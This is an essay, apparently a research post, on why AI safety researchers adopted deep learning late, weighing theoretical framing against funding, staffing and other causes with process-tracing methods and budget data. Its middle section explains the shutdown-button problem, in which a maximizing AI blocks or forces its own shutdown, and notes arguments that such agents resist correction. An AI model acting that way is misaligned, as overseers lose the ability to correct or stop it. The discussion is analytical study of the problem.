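# Explanations other than theoretical framing for AI safety researchers' late turn to deep learning

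## The delay and the explanations offered for it

Deep learning became the main method of artificial intelligence research in the years after 2012. Most people who worked on the risks of advanced AI kept to mathematics and conceptual argument for several more years, and many began to train and test neural networks only in the second half of the 2010s. A common explanation is that they theorized about AI as an ideal maximizer of some goal, so the neural networks of the day seemed irrelevant to them. Rival explanations are scorn from mainstream researchers, doubts about deep learning, a deliberate preference for theory, fear of speeding AI up, or a lack of money, computers and trained people.

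### Deep learning and the 2012 ImageNet result

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, so that they learn their own internal representations from data. In earlier image recognition, researchers mostly designed representations by hand, for example as detectors for edges or textures, and used learning only for the last step.

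Neural networks were already decades old when a contest changed their standing in 2012. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures, and from 2010 a yearly competition used part of it. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every group trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and took the same test. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2 percent, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) gives 25.8 percent as the best result before 2012. AlexNet, the only deep learning entry in 2012, reached 16.4 percent. Three years later another deep network reached 3.57 percent, below a trained human's error of about 5 percent.

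Competitors adopted AlexNet's approach at once. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, as AlexNet had, and so did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. Dotan and Milli argue that this kind of success is self-reinforcing. Researchers take it as a sign that the method will work on other problems, companies build software and chips for the method, and these tools make it easier for others to start using it.

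The rest of computer science took up deep learning more slowly. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) sorted computer scientists' papers on the preprint server arXiv and found 15,602 on deep learning, with an average publication year of 2015.9, and 115,587 on other topics, with an average of 2013.6. Both averages skew late because people post more papers every year, so the gap between them matters more than either figure. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report on the state of AI, shows that the number of deep learning papers grew almost sixfold in the five years to 2019. A safety researcher who had never trained a neural network in 2013 was therefore like most computer scientists. A delay specific to AI safety appears only from around 2015.

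### Who worked on AI risk, and on what

AI safety here means research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, done by people who identified with that aim in the 2010s. The definition excludes people who studied neural network failures for other reasons.

From 2012 to 2014, the AI safety field consisted almost entirely of two small organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first planned to build a safe superintelligent AI, but later shifted its focus to the dangers superintelligent AI would pose. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

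Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history of the field into three eras. The first, until about 2000, was speculative. The second brought more formal reasoning, with tools from decision theory and probability, and led up to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the third, the field gained money and people, and experimental work grew alongside what they call the "largely theoretical" work of earlier years. They attribute part of that change to deep learning, because it gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. The chapter is a narrative history and does not count papers or people, so its 2014 boundary is rough.

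When MIRI changed course in 2013, it turned towards mathematics. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, MIRI cut back public outreach that year to concentrate on technical research, and in 2014 it published papers on decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted). This work was the core of agent foundations, the mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors.

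The shutdown button is an example of such a problem. Suppose an AI system always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its designers add an off button and must decide what score a shutdown earns. The system's best action may be to keep people away from the button if that score is lower than what it expects from carrying on, or to make someone press it if the score is higher.

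The designers might try to set the two equal, so that a cautious plan earns 50 points for certain and a shutdown also earns 50. Now suppose there is also a reckless plan with a 10 percent chance of 100 points and a 90 percent chance of nothing. Alone, the reckless plan is worth only 10 points. But if the system can force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails, it still gets 50 points in those cases, so the reckless plan is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 points, more than the cautious one. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI wrote about this problem in 2015. Burden and colleagues retell it, without the numbers, as a failure of corrigibility, which means that a system's overseers can easily correct it.

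The problem does not depend on what the system is made of. People can work on it with pen and paper, which appeals both to those who believe the problem will outlast any particular technology and to those who have no money for computers.

### How long the delay was

The delay is the time between deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 and the time when much of AI safety research used neural networks. The main events in between, mostly as the *Timeline of AI safety* and its companion on MIRI give them, were these:

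- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition.
- 2013: MIRI turns from outreach to mathematical research.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organises meetings on AI risk, starts up.
- 2015: FLI and MIRI hold a conference in Puerto Rico that brings AI risk wider attention. OpenAI opens, with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
- 2016: The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears, and so does MIRI's paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics.
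- 2017: Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train neural networks on human judgements of the networks' behaviour.
- 2018: MIRI announces that it will by default keep new research to itself.
- 2019: OpenAI presents its language model GPT-2 and at first holds back the full version.

The length of the delay depends on which event is taken as its end. If that event is the first safety paper about neural networks, the delay ended in 2016 with "Concrete Problems", or in 2017 if the paper has to report experiments. Using the first paid safety team at a laboratory gives a similar date, since OpenAI's safety work gathered pace in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) likewise places the start of a more empirical approach around the founding of OpenAI and the arrival of Open Philanthropy. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, though only from 2018,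 and is a severe critic of where the new approach led.

A few papers and one team were only a small part of the field. Neural networks took up a large part of its effort later, at a date that is harder to fix, though anywhere from 2018 to about 2021 seems defensible. Around 2018, by Ngo's account, safety researchers were discussing several schemes for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, while the engineering some of them did was on training models from human feedback. AI Watch, an online directory of the field, lists such schemes under OpenAI and DeepMind, but under MIRI it lists embedded agency, a successor to the earlier agent foundations work. It does not show how many people worked on each. By 2023, Burden and colleagues were treating MIRI's programme as an exception because it had not moved to current neural networks.

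That makes the delay about four years if measured to the earliest papers and teams, and six to nine if measured to the bulk of the work. Measured from 2015, when deep learning had spread well beyond image recognition, the shorter delay is only a year or two. A cause that would explain a one-year delay, such as the time it takes to hire somebody, may be far too weak to explain a six-year one.

### Whose delay it was

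Some people who worried about AI risk were in deep learning from the start. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early commenter on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. According to Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), the opening post of the same series, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning, took up deep learning right after AlexNet, partly because he was concerned about where AI was heading.

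These were exceptions. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna recalled that safety people and machine learning people were "very separate communities" when FLI began its conferences, and that it took work to get them to talk to each other. So the question is mainly about the people and organisations whose job was AI safety, especially MIRI and FHI. But a worried researcher inside a deep learning laboratory had computers, skills and colleagues, so if such a person did no safety experiments before 2016, a shortage of those things cannot be the reason.

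### The explanations

The framing explanation starts with how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others reasoned about superintelligent AI. They treated it as a rational agent that maximizes a utility function, the score in the shutdown example, and concluded that such an agent would have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal. On this view the danger comes from maximization, and it makes little difference whether the maximizer runs on a neural network or on something else. A network that labels photographs does not plan or resist correction, so researchers would seem to learn nothing about the real problem from experiments on it and a good deal from theorems about ideal agents. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* goes so far as to say that an advanced AI that did not resemble a rational maximizer was "barely even conceivable" to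 many of those most worried. The essay uses this claim to dispute high estimates of the chance of catastrophe; that the same picture shaped how researchers spent their time is a further inference. Ngo describes a related barrier in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026). Safety researchers thought in concepts such as corrigibility, machine learning researchers thought in terms of reward functions, and translating between the two was slow and thankless.

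According to Burden and colleagues' history, safety researchers' picture of AI as a rational agent that maximizes expected value followed a trend in AI research at large. The wider field still turned to deep learning, which makes it harder to attribute the delay to framing alone. The picture is also compatible with neural networks, since a network can learn by reinforcement, or trial and error for a reward, and this training pushes it to maximize expected reward. Krueger saw this combination in 2013 and found it alarming. If framing caused the delay, it must have worked together with something the rest of AI research lacked, perhaps the focus on a superintelligence still far off.

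Another explanation is that safety researchers lacked the resources for deep learning, whatever they believed about it. Dotan and Milli point out that deep learning depends more than other methods on computing power, large data sets and special chips. Small non-profits may have had neither the machines nor access to the models that companies trained. Money was also short, since large grants came only from the middle of the decade. Researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and philosophy would have needed training before they could run experiments, and people who already had the skills had well-paid work elsewhere.

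Another explanation is that many machine learning researchers, who had the necessary skills, dismissed AI safety. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Such dismissal would have kept these researchers out of safety work and made it a bad career move for students. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits only a handful of established academics with bringing the subject into the mainstream of the discipline.

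Safety researchers may also have doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI, and so thought that studying it would be a waste of effort. Ngo reports that even after deep learning's early successes, the belief that it would scale up easily took years to spread, and that almost nobody at DeepMind held this belief in its strong form as late as 2019.

Others may have expected neural networks to matter but chosen theory anyway, because they thought nobody could make such systems safe without first understanding what intelligence and goals are. Some feared that hands-on safety work might bring dangerous systems closer, since a technique that makes a network follow instructions also makes it more useful and easier to sell.

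More than one of these explanations can be true, and some may themselves be indirect effects of theoretical framing. For example, an institute whose theory leads it to focus on mathematics hires mathematicians, and a few years later it has too few people who can train a neural network.

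## How competing causes of the delay can be told apart

Nobody can rerun the years after 2012 with a richer MIRI or a different theory of AI. Political scientists have the same problem with wars and reforms, and many of them use a method called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps to decide between hypotheses. The investigator works out what traces each possible cause would have left and then looks for them.

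### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A clue's value depends on what Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, calls the certainty and uniqueness of the prediction behind it. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the explanation is right, and unique if no other known explanation leads to it.

A hoop test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was not in the state on the day of the crime is innocent, but presence in the state proves very little. A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. Somebody who holds a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, though a suspect without one may be guilty too. Film from a bank's security camera is doubly decisive because it can convict the robber and clear everyone else. Evidence that can do neither is a straw in the wind, and Van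 Evera admits that most predictions in political science are of this sort.

The same tests can be applied to the delay. If a lack of computing power held a group back, the experiments it wanted to run must have needed more than it had. This is a hoop test, and it rules out the explanation for any group whose computers stood idle. A smoking gun for the framing explanation would be a letter from 2014 in which a research director turns down a cheap neural network project because such networks are nothing like an ideal agent. Failing to find such a letter would weaken the explanation only slightly, since people seldom write down why they are not doing something.

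Investigators often agree on the facts but disagree about how certain a prediction was. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 with Spain. Van Evera notes that critics point to the leaders' diaries and letters, which never mention a plot, while believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. A similar dispute could arise over a safety group that never asked its donors for computers. It may not have wanted them, or it may have thought there was no point in asking.

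A cause should also leave evidence of the steps through which it worked. If lack of money kept a safety group away from neural networks, there should be signs of projects it planned and dropped, or jobs it wanted to fill but could not pay for.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen when a group's circumstances change. "Experiments" in this table means hands-on work with neural networks.

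| Main cause of the delay | Money arrives | Computing power or model access arrives | People trained in machine learning join | A group has all three but keeps the old theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | More theory of the same kind | Little use of it | They turn to theory, leave, or change the group's mind | Few experiments |
| Lack of money | Experiments start once the group has hired people and bought equipment | Some experiments, if computers were the main cost | Some experiments, if somebody else pays the salaries | Experiments |
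| Lack of computing power or models | Experiments start, if money can buy what is missing | Experiments start soon | Small experiments only | Experiments |
| Lack of trained people | Experiments start slowly, after hiring or training | Little use of it | Experiments start soon | Experiments |
| Dismissal by machine learning researchers | Posts stay empty until the subject becomes respectable | Little change | Experiments start, and more recruits follow | Experiments |
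| Doubt about deep learning | Theory, or experiments with other methods | Little change | Little change, unless they remove the doubt | Few experiments until deep learning's results remove the doubt |
| Deliberate preference for theory | More theory | Little use of it | They work on theory | Few experiments |
| Fear of speeding AI up | Theory, or unpublished experiments | Theory, or unpublished experiments | Theory, or unpublished experiments | Few published experiments |

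The arrival of funding is a weak test of what caused the delay. Grants pay for computers and staff, so if experiments follow a grant, the obstacle may have been a shortage of money, computers or staff. The arrival of new recruits is no better a test, because they bring their own views of AI as well as their skills, and either could lead to experiments.

The last column is more useful for telling framing apart from resources. If a group has money, computers and trained staff but still runs few experiments, a shortage of resources does not explain why. If it does run experiments while keeping the old theory, the theory was not much of a barrier. MIRI's 2016 AAMLS agenda, a list of eight problems about systems like those used in machine learning, may come close to such a case. Even there, framing and a deliberate preference for theory lead to the same prediction. To tell them apart, we would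 need to know whether the researchers thought neural networks were irrelevant or expected them to matter and chose theory anyway.

*Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (Jacobs, 2013) recommends much the same test for political beliefs. People change their ideas slowly, so if material conditions change a lot and behaviour does not, ideas become the more likely cause. Judith Goldstein used this reasoning in a history of American trade policy. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept lowering tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised industries lobbied for protection. Goldstein concluded that a belief in free trade was influencing policy.

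But people also change their minds as evidence builds up. Peter Hall's study of British economic policy, another of Jacobs's examples, describes how officials held on to Keynesian doctrine through years of failure in the 1970s, then gave it up when there were too many failures to explain away. Safety researchers might likewise have kept to their theory until deep learning's successes became too striking to ignore. In that case, a turn to experiments around 2016, just as money arrived, would fit the framing explanation about as well as the resource explanation. Evidence from a group that received money well before or well after its researchers changed their minds would help tell the two explanations apart.

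### Causes that work through other causes

Sunshine makes grass grow through photosynthesis, which Van Evera would call an intervening variable (also known as a mediator) rather than a rival explanation. A shortage of staff may likewise be an intervening variable between framing and the delay, if an institute hired mathematicians because of its theory. Its director might still truthfully attribute the delay to a lack of people.

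Comparing groups with equal numbers of machine learning staff can hide the effect of theory. Such groups might run equal numbers of experiments whatever their theory. But if theory decided whom each group hired, the comparison misses that effect because it holds staff numbers fixed.

Budgets raise the same problem, because donors choose whom to fund. Jacobs describes a similar difficulty in politics. Conservative districts elect conservative representatives, who vote conservatively both out of conviction and to keep their seats, so an observer has trouble telling the two motives apart. Similarly, a donor who thinks of advanced AI as an ideal maximizer will tend to fund researchers who agree, and those researchers then have both an intellectual and a financial reason to stay with theory.

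A lack of money may also have shaped the framing, since a group that cannot afford computers has a motive to believe that it does not need them. The lack of money would then have caused the delay through the framing. Jacobs therefore counts an idea as a cause in its own right only if it does not simply follow from people's material circumstances. Timing can help show this, because a theory that researchers held before they had any use for computers did not come from a lack of them.

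The best way to tell the causes apart is to check each causal link separately. A chain from framing to hiring, from hiring to skills and from skills to the delay has three links, but Van Evera counts six claims to test in such a chain because effects that skip a step also need testing. Job advertisements are useful evidence about the link between framing and hiring. If an institute never looked for machine learning engineers, its lack of them was at least partly its own choice. If it advertised for them and nobody suitable applied, the shortage had an external cause, perhaps high salaries elsewhere or the subject's low standing.

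Dismissal by mainstream researchers is also hard to separate from the safety field's own picture of AI. It kept out the people most likely to object to that picture, so the picture met less criticism, which may have made the field look even stranger to machine learning researchers. In a cycle like this, how it began matters less than whether changing one part would have been enough to break it.

Deep learning's successes may have attracted donors to AI safety and changed researchers' minds at the same time. Funding and deep learning experiments would then rise together even if the funding had no effect on the experiments.

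### When several causes were each enough

Calling something a cause usually implies that the outcome would not have happened without it. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, points out that evidence from inside a single case is poorly suited to showing this. For example, Wang discusses a study of the Second Chechen War that showed that the arrival of foreign fighters was followed by schools and training camps, and then by suicide bombings. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt objected that the study offered no evidence of what would have happened without the fighters or the camps.

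The causes of the delay are also hard to tell apart because several may each have been enough to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, a group's theory might have kept it from working on neural networks until 2018, and a lack of money might have done so until 2016. Between 2012 and 2016, either obstacle would have been enough. With more money but the same theory, the group would still have started in 2018, whereas a change of theory alone would have let it start in 2016. An observer who saw a large grant arrive in 2016 and change nothing might conclude that money never mattered. But before 2016, the lack of money would have prevented the work even if the group had changed its theory. The sensible question is therefore how much earlier the work would have begun without each obstacle, and without both.

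Runhardt proposes looking for similar cases in which the suspected cause is absent. Wang adds that different causes usually produce outcomes that differ in detail, even when the general result is the same. This suggests examining what safety researchers did during the delay. A group that lacked only computing power would probably have run the small experiments its hardware allowed and planned larger ones. If theoretical framing caused the delay, even the small experiments should be missing. If the stigma around AI safety caused it, some machine learning researchers might have done relevant work under another name, such as robustness.

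These causes do not exclude one another. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that truly exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, although methods for comparing explanations mostly assume them. Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Africa, and showed that the same evidence can support different and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the analysis allows rival explanations to overlap.

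### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can combine clues that are not decisive individually. A researcher starts with the odds of one explanation against another before considering the evidence. For each piece of evidence, the researcher estimates how probable it would be under each explanation, divides the first probability by the second, and multiplies the odds by this ratio. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to do this for historical cases.

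Lack of money and theoretical framing are two possible explanations for a safety group's delay. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates about a real group, the two explanations start at even odds. The group then starts to train neural networks within a year of its first large grant. The probability of this is 60 percent if lack of money caused the delay and 20 percent if framing did. The first probability is three times the second, so the odds become 3 to 1 for money, a probability of 75 percent.

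Now an older memo turns up in which the group's director calls neural networks a distraction. The probability of such a memo is 45 percent if framing caused the delay and 30 percent if lack of money did, since poor groups also like to present necessity as a choice. The memo is therefore 1.5 times as likely under framing, which lowers the odds that money was the cause from 3:1 to 2:1, or from 75 to 67 percent.

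Other inputs give other answers:

| Change to the example | Odds, money to framing | Probability that money was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Starting odds of 3 to 1 for framing | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Experiments after the grant only 1.5 times as likely under lack of money | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Memo 4 times as likely under framing | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| A separate group also starts experiments after a grant | 6 to 1 | 86% |
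| That other group partly copied the first | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| That other group simply copied the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The last three rows show why independence matters. If the two groups were unconnected, the second group's experiments multiply the odds by 3 again. If the second group shared an office with the first and tended to copy its projects, its experiments were likely anyway once the first group had begun, so the multiplier might be only 1.2. If it copied everything, the multiplier is 1 and its experiments add no evidence.

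The example also leaves out the possibility that both causes mattered. Fairfield and Charman recommend turning overlapping explanations into exclusive ones, such as "mainly money", "mainly framing" and "both about equally". Suppose each of these starts with a probability of one third, and that under "both" the experiments after the grant have a probability of 40 percent and the memo 45 percent. Multiplying the two figures for each explanation gives 0.18 for money, 0.09 for framing and 0.18 for both, so the final probabilities are 40, 20 and 40 percent. Adding "both" leaves the odds between money and framing at 2 to 1 but lowers the probability of "mainly money" from 67 to 40 percent without any new evidence.

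The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on which explanations are being compared. Fairfield and Charman apply the method to a Chilean reform of 2005 that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Their preferred explanation is that a public appeal to equality forced the right-wing opposition to give way. Government insiders had said that the opposition blocked the same measure on several earlier occasions. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony a thousand times as likely under their explanation as under the idea that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, because the institutions had not changed. They judge it only about twice as likely under their explanation as under another rival, that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. Similarly, the director's memo may be fair evidence that framing, rather than lack of money, explains the delay, but almost useless for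 choosing between framing and doubt about deep learning.

Such figures depend heavily on how strong the researcher assumes each piece of evidence to be. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, invent a case with twelve pieces of evidence, nine for a hypothesis and three against. A researcher who treats ordinary evidence as five times as likely under the hypothesis it favours, and one secret memo as fifty times, gets odds of 156,250 to 1. A more cautious colleague who uses 1.5 and 2 gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence. López and colleagues propose counting the items on each side and leaving their strength out of the basic calculation. That removes one source of arbitrariness, but their simple model treats the items as independent. In a small field whose members read the same forum, ten posts that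 repeat one explanation could easily be counted as ten pieces of evidence.

Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can give vague judgements a false precision. They consider the method more useful for finding where people disagree. Two readers of the director's memo may discover that they differ only over how often poor groups write such memos.

### What different kinds of evidence are worth

Documents from the time are the best evidence of what people believed before they knew how deep learning would turn out, but their reliability depends on whom they were written for. Jacobs generally trusts private discussions among colleagues more than public statements, since people who are trying to solve a problem together have less reason to disguise their thinking. For AI safety, most of the surviving record is public, and much of it was written for donors or possible recruits. People asking for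 donations will stress what money could do, whether or not money was the main obstacle.

If a record is nearly complete, the absence of a topic can be evidence that nobody thought of it. Jacobs studied the design of Germany's public pension scheme of 1889 and found no sign that officials had discussed whether later governments might raid the fund, which they did within 30 years. The transcripts were fairly full, and some of the speakers would have gained from raising the danger, so Jacobs infers that they did not think of it. Blog posts and annual reports are much less complete, so an AI safety group that never mentioned the price of graphics cards in public may still have discussed it regularly in private.

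Later recollections can fill such gaps, but hindsight biases them. Now that deep learning has succeeded, it is more comfortable to remember lacking computers than misjudging the technology, while a critic of the old theories is tempted to blame misjudgment. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. If a former employee would blame the budget in any case, the statement does not help to distinguish the explanations. A recollection is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest or when a document from the time supports it.

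Comparing the periods before and after an event comes closer to showing what would have happened without it. But the effects of individual events are hard to separate here because, within about two years, AI safety had its Puerto Rico conference, OpenAI launched and Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority. An event that changed only one thing for one group, even a small grant, may therefore be more informative than the combined changes of 2015 and 2016.

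Comparisons between fields avoid that problem if the fields are similar enough. In 1969 Van Evera compared two neighbouring Mississippi counties, both with black majorities and alike in nearly every social and economic respect. Black candidates had won county-wide elections in one and lost badly in the other. The winning county had a community of black farmers who owned their land and so did not need to fear eviction by white landlords. The same link between economic independence and political activity then appeared in a check of all 29 black-majority counties in the state.

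No two research fields are as alike as those counties. Research on fairness in machine learning could be compared with AI safety, but its researchers differed from safety researchers in training and subject as well as theory. If people in such a field ran neural network experiments on budgets no larger than MIRI's, lack of money alone is a poor explanation for MIRI's delay. But the delay could still be due to any of the other differences between the fields rather than to theoretical framing.

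## Budgets and grants, 2012 to 2019

AI safety had very little money when deep learning took off. Seb Farquhar estimated in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Before 2014, when Farquhar's series starts, MIRI usually raised about $1 million a year, according to Gaensbauer's *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016).

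These sums were small enough that a lack of money could plausibly have caused the delay. Judging whether it did requires knowing how much neural network research would have cost and what the organisations did once they had more money.

### Farquhar's estimates

Farquhar counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and tried to enter money in the year they spent it rather than the year a donor promised it. In 2014 FHI spent $0.8 million, mostly on strategy (how advanced AI might arrive and what to do about it), and MIRI spent $0.95 million on technical research. The estimates for technical work, in millions of dollars, were these:

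| Technical AI safety work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Total | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |

The non-profit figures come mostly from budgets, but the company figures are guesses. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time went to safety and assumed that each full-time person cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. The guesses for the other two companies amount to about one and a half full-time people at OpenAI and half of one at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group.

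This method probably overstates the growth. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016, but the $1 million estimate for that year is about what three or four people would cost for the full year. Several researchers also moved from non-profits to companies. Farquhar estimates that a lightly funded non-profit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much as before, and might do much the same work. The forecast for 2017 is even rougher. Farquhar's itemised table adds up to only $9.09 million, partly because it leaves out spending on rationality training.

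The estimates also exclude relevant work by people outside the AI safety community, such as computer scientists who study how to verify software. They show what self-identified safety researchers could afford, which is what matters in explaining the delay.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated 2019 spending on AI safety at about $40 million. It used a database of grants and counted only effective altruists' money, so the figure is not exactly comparable with Farquhar's series, but the growth is far too large for the difference in method to explain. MIRI alone expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 (*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, 2024), over three times the whole field's budget in 2014.

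### What $1.75 million could buy in 2014

Staff accounted for most of the cost of research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy calculated that an extra $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher including overhead. At that price, the entire field's 2014 budget would have paid for five to seven researchers.

Graphics cards, the chips used to train neural networks, were cheap by comparison, and AlexNet had needed two. If a top consumer card cost about $1,000 and the rest of the computer another $1,000, a tenth of MIRI's 2014 budget would have bought nearly fifty such machines. One additional researcher cost at least as much per year as 125 machines.

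MIRI could have afforded the equipment for small experiments in 2014, but it would have had more trouble paying someone to run them, especially someone Google also wanted to hire. Salaries are therefore a much stronger explanation for the late turn to deep learning than hardware costs, at least for experiments of AlexNet's size.

MIRI's own plans point the same way. In a fundraising appeal, Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, set out what the institute would do at five levels of funding:

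- $250,000: hire one to three more researchers, on top of three current ones and two about to start.
- $500,000: grow to ten core researchers and perhaps hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.
- $1.5 million: recruit top mathematicians from around the world and make more competitive job offers.
- $3 million: upgrade equipment, host conferences and run programming tournaments.
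- $6 million: start a second research team that would approach the problem from another angle.

The appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors. None of its five funding levels mentions experiments with neural networks, and better equipment appears only at the fourth level, after mathematicians.

If lack of money had been keeping MIRI from experiments it wanted to run, this fundraising appeal was an obvious place to say so. However, an appeal may not include everything an organisation wants, and these donors presumably liked the research MIRI was already doing. The last item does give the money explanation some support, because MIRI was open to a different approach but thought it would need several times its current budget before it could try one.

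### MIRI's budget from 2015 to 2019

MIRI's spending roughly sextupled between 2014 and 2019. The forecasts in this table are those it published beforehand or quoted later, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Forecast | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 2017 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 4.4 to 5.5 | about 6 |

MIRI's income was $1.58 million in 2015 and $2.29 million in 2016, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). The institute ran a small deficit in 2015, and in 2016 it took in half a million dollars more than it spent. Open Philanthropy found that it had $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve in 2016, more than a year's expenses. MIRI could have bought a few computers with that money, although a cautious charity would not use its reserves to hire permanent staff.

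By 2017 MIRI was having more trouble finding people than money. MIRI (2017) expected to finish the year well under budget because more researchers had left than it had planned for, and offered excellent applicants "whatever salary they would need". A year later MIRI (2018) reported that it had received much more money than it expected, and that the surplus had let it run more workshops for computer scientists, pay more competitive salaries, raise the pay of staff who had accepted little, expand its internships and be less strict about the price of offices. It did not list computing power among these changes. The spending on salaries suggests that low pay had been a handicap in earlier years.

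The timing of MIRI's spending also suggests that money was not the main obstacle to deep learning work there. Spending grew by almost three quarters in 2015, but the five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best were all in agent foundations. MIRI announced AAMLS, its machine learning agenda, in May 2016, before its first grant from Open Philanthropy and in a year when spending rose by only 6 percent. The largest increases came in 2018 and 2019. MIRI hired engineers with that money, but according to MIRI (2019), a significant portion of its work by the end of 2019 was in Haskell, a language that few people use for neural networks.

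### FLI's grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute's grant programme was the first large source of money for AI safety research at universities. It followed the Puerto Rico conference, and Elon Musk paid for most of it. By the institute's count, 37 researchers received $6.5 million. Nearly 300 people applied, so many academics were willing to research AI safety once someone offered to fund it.

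Few of them proposed to work on deep learning. Only one of the 21 technical projects from this round on Farquhar's list mentions it in the title, "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Titles are a rough guide to methods, and a project on the security of machine learning systems could easily have involved neural networks too. But Open Philanthropy, which added $1.186 million to the round, also thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented.

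Several applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds of FLI's grant competition, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the size of the grants was partly to blame. FLI had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some applicants told Open Philanthropy that so little money hardly justified the long application. Open Philanthropy never got to ask those who dropped out why they did, so this remains a guess. Their withdrawal is still some of the best evidence for the money explanation, because they already had the skills.

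Even successful applicants received small grants. Open Philanthropy's staff noted with surprise in their *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that many three-year projects had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. At the prices above, $60,000 would have bought thirty machines with graphics cards but left nothing for salaries. The staff had also become more worried that some researchers were applying the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway.

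People disagreed at the time about whether the field could have used much more money. Gaensbauer guessed that it could have put $10 to $25 million to good use in 2016, and that FLI could easily have given away more than twice as much. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy would have contributed more if it had seen more projects worth funding. Open Philanthropy's own account supports the commenter, since its contribution was enough to fund every proposal the review panel had put in the strongest group. But the shortage of good proposals could itself be due to years without funding, since people don't train students for a field that cannot pay them.

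### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy soon became the largest funder of AI safety. These were its main grants to the organisations discussed here:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
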